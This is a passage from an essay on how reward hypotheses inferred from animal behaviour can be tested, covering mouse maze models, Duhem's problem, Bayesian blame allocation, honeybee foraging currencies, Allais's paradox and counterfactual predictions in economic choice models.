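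The informative parts of an explore map are therefore its departures from a uniform reward. In Ke and colleagues' explore mode, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.7 for reaching the water port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1 for leaving. These values make sense if the port has just run dry. But the reward for reaching the port is still substantial, so the mouse is not purely exploring, and the "explore" label may also cover some attempts to drink.

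Curiosity would probably make a mouse prefer places it hasn't visited lately. A fixed reward for each node can't represent this preference, and a reward that also depends on the previous node can hardly do so. Ke and colleagues found that letting the reward depend on the last three or four nodes improved the predictions further, although it barely changed which goal the model inferred at each step. The better predictions are some evidence that mice remember where they have been, but a habit of turning in a certain sequence would improve the predictions too.

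### What a better fit supports

The gap between −0.73 and −0.65 is per step. Over a held-out fifth of the data, about 24,000 steps, it adds up to about 1,900 in log-likelihood. By ordinary statistical standards, that would be overwhelming evidence for Sheng and colleagues' model as a whole.

However, in that model, the network that infers the current goal receives the mouse's current move as an input, which may inflate the score. Suppose one goal always leads left and another always leads right. A network that has the move can pick the matching goal every time, so the model appears to have predicted the move perfectly. More goals would give the network more to choose from, which could also be one reason the fit kept improving.

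Zhu and colleagues' result has a smaller problem of the same kind, because they ran their program from ten random starting points and reported the run that did best on the test data. These papers also set aside trips or stretches of the record for testing, rather than whole mice, so a good score shows that a model can predict more behaviour from mostly the same animals.

Even a fair comparison would favour a whole set of assumptions without showing which of them improved the fit, and some of them cannot affect the fit. If any move can have its own reward, then whatever the discount factor, some choice of rewards will reproduce any given set of turning probabilities. So how well such models fit can't show whether mice plan ahead. It tests only how well a few sets of turning probabilities, and a rule for switching between them, describe the data. Ke and colleagues' model has much the same freedom,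 because a reward that depends on the current and previous nodes amounts to a reward for the move between them.

In simulations, the model that fits best can be worse than another at recovering a particular reward. In the grid used by Zhu and colleagues, a simulated animal sometimes headed for a goal and sometimes gave up and returned to the start. Their model predicted the animal's moves better than the smooth model did, but its error for the reward behind heading for the goal was 5.58, compared with 2.97 for the smooth model at its best setting. Their model was better at recovering the reward behind giving up.

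Sheng and colleagues got a similar result from a harder version of this task. Their model fit best, but a model with a single reward had a slightly smaller error for the first goal (2.06 versus 2.40) and a larger error for the second.

All four groups also tested their methods on simulated animals that changed goals in roughly the way their model assumed. Ashwood and colleagues simulated smooth changes, Zhu and colleagues sudden ones, Ke and colleagues a reward that depended on the animal's history, and Sheng and colleagues an animal that grew more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. Each method did well on its own test, which shows that it can work when its assumptions about switching are roughly right. The tests don't show that those assumptions are right for mice.

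Comparisons within a single paper are more informative because researchers can change one assumption at a time. Ke and colleagues separately added memory of the previous node and a link between switching and location, and each improved predictions in the maze. They repeated the comparison on mice wandering in an empty arena, where the states were short movements such as sniffing and grooming. Adding memory made predictions worse in the arena, perhaps because the researchers had merged repeated movements, so one step could cover very different lengths of time. The data can therefore count against an assumption about memory, provided the rest of the model stays the same.

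The arena experiment also measured dopamine, which correlated with the inferred rewards in two of the five modes (0.40 and 0.48). This gives those two modes some support beyond the behavioural data, although even the higher correlation accounts for only 23 per cent of the variation.

### Hunting crickets and learning a maze

In the newest work in this line, Jha and colleagues model an animal's rewards as either switching over time or changing gradually with experience, depending on the task. In mice catching crickets, they found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as the animals learned. In both cases, the models predicted held-out actions, and behaviour simulated from them reproduced key features of the mice's performance. Simulation is a stronger check than predicting one move at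 a time, because small errors can build up over a long run.

A mouse that is still learning changes its beliefs, and a change in belief can look like a change in reward. Suppose a mouse at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a cue leads to water, and later becomes certain of it. An analyst who assumed that the mouse had been certain from the start would infer that water had become five times as rewarding. The earlier analyses largely avoided this problem. When Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips, they happened to leave out roughly the first 25 by each mouse, and Ke and colleagues relied on the mice having learned the way to the water within an hour.

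An experimenter could help separate the two explanations by introducing unfamiliar cues once the mouse has learned the old ones. If learning changed only the mouse's beliefs, its inferred liking for water should fall to about its starting level, then rise again as the mouse learns the new cues.

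## When the assumptions can be checked or made harmless

Every science relies on auxiliary assumptions, and most still manage to reject false hypotheses. Physicists abandoned Newton's theory of light, for example, even though Duhem was right that no single experiment could force them to. The difficulties of testing an inferred reward are partly the ordinary ones of research, but independent evidence is available for only some of the assumptions behind an inferred reward.

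The philosopher Elliott Sober made such evidence a condition of testing in *Testability* (1999). For Sober, a test always compares a hypothesis with a rival. An observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if

P(O | H₁ and A) > P(O | H₂ and A)

where A stands for the auxiliary assumptions, which must be the same on both sides. We also need good reasons to believe A, and those reasons must not depend on assuming that H₁, H₂ or O is true.

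In the fork example, the near patch is one step away and the far patch is three. Suppose the animal visits both equally often, and one biologist thinks the far food is worth 1.23 times the near food while another thinks it is worth 1.52 times. With γ at 0.9, the even split supports the first biologist if the far path takes three steps and the second if a detour makes it five. Using the same path length for both hypotheses treats them equally, but the conclusion can still be wrong if that length is wrong. The biologists can settle the length by timing the walk, whatever they believe about the food.

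The discount factor is harder to check. If the first biologist obtained γ = 0.9 by assuming a ratio of 1.23 and working backwards from the even split, the hypothesis was bound to fit that split. Sober's condition rules this out. It also rules out the trivial defence of assuming "if this theory is true, then what we observed will happen", since the observation is the only reason to believe that assumption. Manski proposed asking people for their expectations, which can meet the condition for assumptions about beliefs.

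*On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* (Lutz, 2011) objects that Sober's restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are partly redundant, partly unjustified and much too weak. The sequel, *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II* (2011), argues that Sober's criterion fails four requirements that follow from his position or that his arguments presuppose. Both papers criticize a general definition of which claims are testable, which someone inferring rewards doesn't need. It still seems sensible to ask for separate evidence for the assumptions in any particular test.

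### How much blame the reward hypothesis should take

Evidence for an assumption is rarely conclusive, so we also need to know how much a failed prediction should count against a hypothesis when we are only fairly sure of the assumptions. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which Jon Dorling applied to Duhem's problem in 1979.

Let H be the hypothesis that the far food is worth twice the near food, and let A be the assumption that the animal knows the far patch always holds food. The data D are a record in which the animal mostly takes the near path. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of A, and that D has a probability of

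- 0.02 if H and A are both true
- 0.5 if H is false and A is true
- 0.3 if A is false, whatever the food is worth

If A has a probability of 0.9, then

P(D | H) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048

P(D | not H) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

Since H started at 0.5, its new probability is 0.048/(0.048 + 0.48), or 0.09. If A has a probability of only 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.29.

More extreme data would hardly help in the second case. Even if D were impossible under H and A together, the probability of H would fall only to 0.27, because the animal might not know about the food. The observer would learn more by finding separate evidence for A. Raising the probability of A to 0.9 before using the same data would bring the probability of H down to 0.09.

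The result also depends on how well the rivals to H explain the data. In the last two rows of the table, we assume that they explain it as badly as H does.

| P(D), if H is false and A is true | P(A) before | P(H) after | P(A) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

When H's rivals fit the evidence just as badly, H keeps its probability and only the assumption becomes less probable. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, considers this the most important factor and illustrates it with the motion of the moon. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon appeared to be speeding up. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations contradicted the theory. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up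 the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

Dorling gives the theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. After the failure, the theory is at 0.897 and the assumption at 0.003. The theory's probability barely falls because almost none of its serious rivals could explain the moon's motion either. Dorling estimates that only about 2 per cent of the probability astronomers gave to rival theories went to ones that could explain it. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.07.

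Dorling contrasts this with the social sciences, where it is usually easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicts the unexpected result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, which was consistent with most other theories, so the failed prediction badly damaged Marx's theory.

Inferred rewards can resemble either case. If the analyst lets each patch have its own reward, some other reward will usually explain the animal's choices, and a specific reward hypothesis can lose most of its probability. But if both patches hold the same food and only food can carry reward, an even split is improbable under every reward the model allows, so it counts against the assumptions instead.

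Michael Strevens tried in 2001 to separate the effect of refuting H and A together from everything else the data might show. If the data matter only because they refute the combination, and H and A are independent, the new probability of H is

P(H) · (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) · P(A))

For the numbers above, this gives 0.09 when A starts at 0.9 and 0.33 when it starts at 0.5. The formula leaves out how well the rivals explain the data. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. In the last two rows of the table, for example, the full calculation leaves H at 0.5, while Strevens's formula still gives 0.09 and 0.33. For inferred rewards, the full calculation seems better because the available rival rewards vary so much with the choice of features.

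Both calculations also treat H and A as independent, but sometimes they aren't. Hunger may make an animal value food more and wait for it less patiently. If A is an assumption about patience, evidence for a high value of food could also be evidence against A.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, makes the more basic objection that Dorling's calculation doesn't show whether the theory or the assumption is at fault unless something justifies the initial probabilities. Dorling shows that scientists with certain beliefs should blame the assumption, but scientists whose beliefs about the theory and the assumption were swapped should blame the theory. Hartmann (2024) is also sceptical of Dorling's approach as a way to reconstruct history, but defends Bayesian methods for analysing scientific reasoning.

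Mayo would first ask whether the assumption has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. If it hasn't, the failed prediction gives no good reason to reject the theory. The failed prediction doesn't show that the assumption is false either, so Mayo thinks Dorling's figure of 0.003 goes too far. To reject the assumption, scientists would need positive evidence that tidal friction was slowing the earth's rotation enough to explain the discrepancy.

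Mayo seems right that the initial probabilities need support from outside the calculation. An observer who knows nothing about an animal's patience can't create evidence by writing down a probability of 0.9. But the calculation can still help us decide what to investigate next, since it shows when a hypothesis remains plausible only because an assumption is in doubt.

### What honeybees maximise

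Biologists who study foraging have dealt with these problems since before inverse reinforcement learning existed. They usually propose a *currency*, the quantity that an animal's behaviour maximises, and calculate from it what the animal should do. A proposed currency is a claim about what natural selection has favoured, and the animal may maximise it by following a simple rule. But testing it has the same structure as testing a reward hypothesis, because a currency predicts behaviour only when combined with assumptions about costs and constraints.

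Honeybees provide a good example. They carry nectar home in a stomach called the crop, and they often leave flowers that still have plenty of nectar before the crop is full. A common model assumed that bees maximise their net rate of energy gain, and predicted that they would fill it. Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston re-examined the problem in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop* (1985). They pointed out that nectar is heavy, so each extra load makes the rest of the trip more costly. They then compared two currencies:

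net rate = (energy gained − energy spent) / time

efficiency = (energy gained − energy spent) / energy spent

Some invented numbers show why the cost of carrying nectar matters. Suppose the flowers are 50 seconds from the hive and 10 seconds apart. Each flower gives 50 units of energy, and the crop holds the nectar of 50 flowers. An empty bee spends 1 unit per second in flight, and the nectar from each flower adds a fraction c to that. A bee that visits n flowers then spends approximately

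100 + 10n + c · (5n² + 50n)

units of energy on a trip that lasts 100 + 10n seconds. The table shows how many flowers the bee should visit.

| Extra flight cost for each flower's nectar | To maximise net rate | To maximise efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 (full crop) | 50 (full crop) |
| 2% | 50 (full crop) | 32 |
| 5.7% | 32 | 19 |

If carrying nectar had no energy cost, a bee would fill its crop whether it was maximising efficiency or net rate. If we saw a bee leave after 32 flowers and didn't know the cost, we couldn't tell whether it was maximising efficiency at a cost of 2 per cent or net rate at a cost of 5.7 per cent. We could find out by measuring the cost separately.

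Schmid-Hempel and colleagues used separate measurements of energy use in this way. The bees' loads agreed with the predictions for efficiency and less well with those for net rate. The comparison largely meets Sober's condition, because the energy a bee uses to fly with a load doesn't depend on which currency is correct, and both predictions used the same values for it. The researchers also suggested that efficiency might matter to a bee because a worker's condition seems to deteriorate the more it flies, so it may be able to do only a limited amount of flying in its life.

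The result doesn't rule out every other currency. A bee might also return early because it gains something from contact with the hive, such as information about better flowers. An analyst who compared only net rate and efficiency would miss this possibility.

Varying the environment can help when nobody has measured the cost. In the invented example, suppose the experimenter moves the flowers 20 seconds apart. A bee maximising efficiency at a cost of 2 per cent should now leave after 22 flowers, while one maximising net rate at 5.7 per cent should leave after 16. Moving the flowers therefore makes it possible to distinguish two explanations that gave the same prediction for the original flowers. This is the same idea as observing an animal with the same reward in two environments, and it works only if the bee's currency stays the same when the flowers move.

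### Repairs and excuses

When a model of bee behaviour failed, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues changed its costs and currency and kept the idea that bees maximise something. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had complained about such repairs in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They thought that when one adaptive explanation of a trait failed, biologists looked for another and hardly ever considered that the trait might not be an adaptation.

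One of their examples was an experiment with mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model and their own mates at first, but were much less aggressive later. Barash explained this as a way to avoid raising another male's young, a danger that has passed once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might simply have learnt that the model was harmless. To find out, an experimenter could show the model for the first time to males whose mates had already laid. Barash had not done this, so his experiment could not show whether the males became less aggressive because they had less to gain from attacking or because they knew the model was harmless.

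John Maynard Smith had already warned in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978) that the search for such explanations could become a test of ingenuity. He gave the usual defence that biologists test specific hypotheses about the currency, the constraints and inheritance, not optimality itself. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith repeated the point in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990), arguing that optimality models test our understanding of the constraints on evolution.

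Parker's research on dung flies is an example. The longer a male mates with a female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but with diminishing returns, and he could spend the time looking for another female. Parker estimated these returns and the average time needed to find a new mate, and calculated that males should mate for about 41 minutes. They mated for about 36. Something in the model was therefore wrong, but Parker had separate evidence for the main inputs, which limits what one can plausibly change to explain the difference.

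This reply answers part of the charge. Changing an assumption after a failure is reasonable if independent evidence supports the change, or if the new model makes predictions that could fail. The repair to the honeybee model met both conditions, since the energy used to carry nectar could be measured and implied that bees' loads would change with the distance between flowers. Adding an unmeasured benefit of leaving early, set to whatever value fitted each bee's load, would have met neither. But the reply doesn't protect biologists from considering too few kinds of explanation, as the bluebirds show, because anyone who compares only rewards will always conclude that the agent has one.

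Banning repairs would be too strict, because some of them lead to discoveries. Gershman (2019) observes that psychologists often treat resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning, but that the kind of assumption that protects a belief from such evidence also led astronomers to Neptune. There is also no fixed number of repairs after which a theory becomes unreasonable. Mongin reads Duhem as saying that scientists can sometimes settle where the fault lies, but only after a long exchange in which new evidence keeps favouring one side and the other side keeps reinterpreting it.

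### How the evidence against expected utility theory built up

Mongin tests this reading on the version of expected utility theory for known probabilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. People soon noticed counterexamples, such as a mountaineer who prefers life to death but would rather make a climb with a 95 per cent chance of survival than be certain of staying alive. Supporters treated such cases as limits on where the theory applied. Mongin thinks this one-sided defence was useful because it gave economists time to apply the theory to insurance and finance.

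Allais devised his example, with its prizes of 100 and 500 million francs, to attack the claim that a rational person must obey the theory. It became evidence about real behaviour only when psychologists and economists turned it into experiments, mostly in the 1970s. They did not always control for whether people received real money or for how they presented the choices. But they kept finding the same broad pattern when they repeated the experiments under varied conditions, and Mongin considers this enough to trust the observations.

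In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tested expected utility theory by estimating each person's utility function and then checking whether it predicted further choices. They relied on statistical assumptions that, in Mongin's view, largely determined what their data could show. Allais's pair of choices tests the theory without estimating utility functions, because anyone who strictly prefers the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other violates the theory, whatever the prizes are worth to them.

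By the early 1980s, most decision theorists regarded the theory as refuted as a description of behaviour. Mongin agrees, and notes that no adequate replacement was ready at the time, although the philosopher Imre Lakatos had held that scientists can reject a theory only when they have a better one. The best-known candidate, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), implied that people could choose an option plainly worse than another unless they had weeded it out beforehand. Most theorists found this unacceptable. A more successful alternative, which weights each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes, came later.

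The refutation still depends on the auxiliary assumption that people behave in ordinary life as they do in experiments. Mongin suggests that many economists still use the theory because they doubt this assumption.

It was also hard to tell which part of the theory was false. Most critics blamed the axiom of *independence*. We can describe each of Allais's options as an 89 per cent chance of one prize and an 11 per cent chance of another, where the second prize is either 100 million or a ticket with a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. Both options in a choice have the same 89 per cent prize, which is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared prize makes no difference, so people should make the same choice between the 100 million and the ticket both times.

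But the argument also assumes that people treat a lottery with a ticket to another lottery as a prize the same as a simple lottery with the same final chances. Mongin calls this the reduction of compound lotteries. Someone who violates it could accept independence and still make Allais's choices. In a later experiment that tested independence separately, violations were significantly less common and less systematic. Mongin concludes that it is fair to blame independence and reduction jointly, and that one might locate the fault more precisely with a different set of axioms.

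So decades of evidence justified rejecting a theory about what people maximise, even though researchers could not isolate the faulty part. This is encouraging for the study of rewards, but few reward hypotheses have been studied as much. A researcher who fits one model to one set of recordings is in a position more like Mosteller and Nogee's than like that of the theory's later critics. The case also suggests that a researcher may have to judge some assumptions together, such as how much the far food is worth to the animal and how confident the animal is of finding it.

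### Conclusions that survive a change of assumptions

Allais's test works without anyone measuring utility because its prediction is the same for every utility function. When researchers cannot check an assumption, they can similarly try every version of it they consider defensible and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues applied this idea to economic predictions in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021). They worked out when all the rewards that fit the same behaviour must lead to the same predicted response to a change, such as a change in the rewards, the dynamics or the available actions. They illustrated the results with simulated firms entering and leaving a market.

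A simple version of such a market shows the difference. Each year, a firm outside the market decides whether to enter, and a firm inside decides whether to stay. We know that γ is 0.9 and σ is 1, and that 21 per cent of the firms outside enter each year and 96 per cent of those inside stay. We don't know what a firm gets for its equipment when it leaves. If the equipment is worthless, the choices imply that entry costs 4 and that staying earns 0.5 a year. If it sells for 5, they imply that entry costs 8.5 and that staying earns 1 a year. We could not tell these explanations apart from any record of entries and exits.

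Suppose the government wants to encourage new firms. It could pay each entrant either a fixed grant of 1 or a quarter of the cost of entry.

| | Equipment sells for nothing | Equipment sells for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that enter now | 21% | 21% |
| Firms that enter with a grant of 1 | 29% | 29% |
| Firms that enter if the government pays a quarter of the cost | 29% | 38% |

The prediction about the fixed grant is safe because the grant adds the same amount to the reward for entering under both explanations. A quarter of the entry cost is 1 under the first explanation and about 2.1 under the second, so the prediction that uses this amount depends on the unknown price of used equipment. An economist who assumed the equipment was worthless, just to get a unique answer, would get the first prediction right and might get the second badly wrong.

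If the economist believes only that the price lies between 0 and 5, they can predict only that between 29 and 38 per cent of outside firms will enter under the second policy. This prediction is less precise but still useful, because the policy would attract at least as many entrants as the fixed grant anywhere in that range. The economist could narrow the range by checking second-hand prices.

The study of Danish car taxes that Rawat and Rust describe needed this kind of calculation. It found that Denmark could make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by cutting its tax on new cars and raising its tax on petrol. Economists know how much a tax cut would take off the price of a car, so the cut is more like the fixed grant than a percentage of an unknown cost. But to make the prediction, they also need to know how much buyers care about money and how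 the prices of used cars would respond.

Even the safe prediction about the fixed grant depends on the assumed γ, dynamics and softmax rule. An analyst who doubts these has to vary them too. Manski calls the resulting trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

At the original fork, suppose the observer thinks γ is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the animal's confidence of finding the far food is between 80 and 100 per cent. An even split then implies that the far food is worth between 1.11 and 1.73 times the near food. The observer can conclude that the animal prefers the far food, but can't give a precise ratio.

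That conclusion holds only if the observer has left out nothing important. Suppose the animal also enjoys the far path, and the enjoyment is worth 0.2 at the fork when the near food is worth 1. Then, with γ at 0.9 and complete confidence in finding the food, the far food is worth only 0.96. So the observer can leave γ uncertain within that range, but needs to know whether the path is pleasant. The observer could test this by emptying both patches, letting the animal learn that they are empty, and counting how often it takes each path. With σ at 0.1, the animal should split its visits evenly if neither path is pleasant, and take the far path 88 per cent of the time if its enjoyment of that path is worth 0.2.
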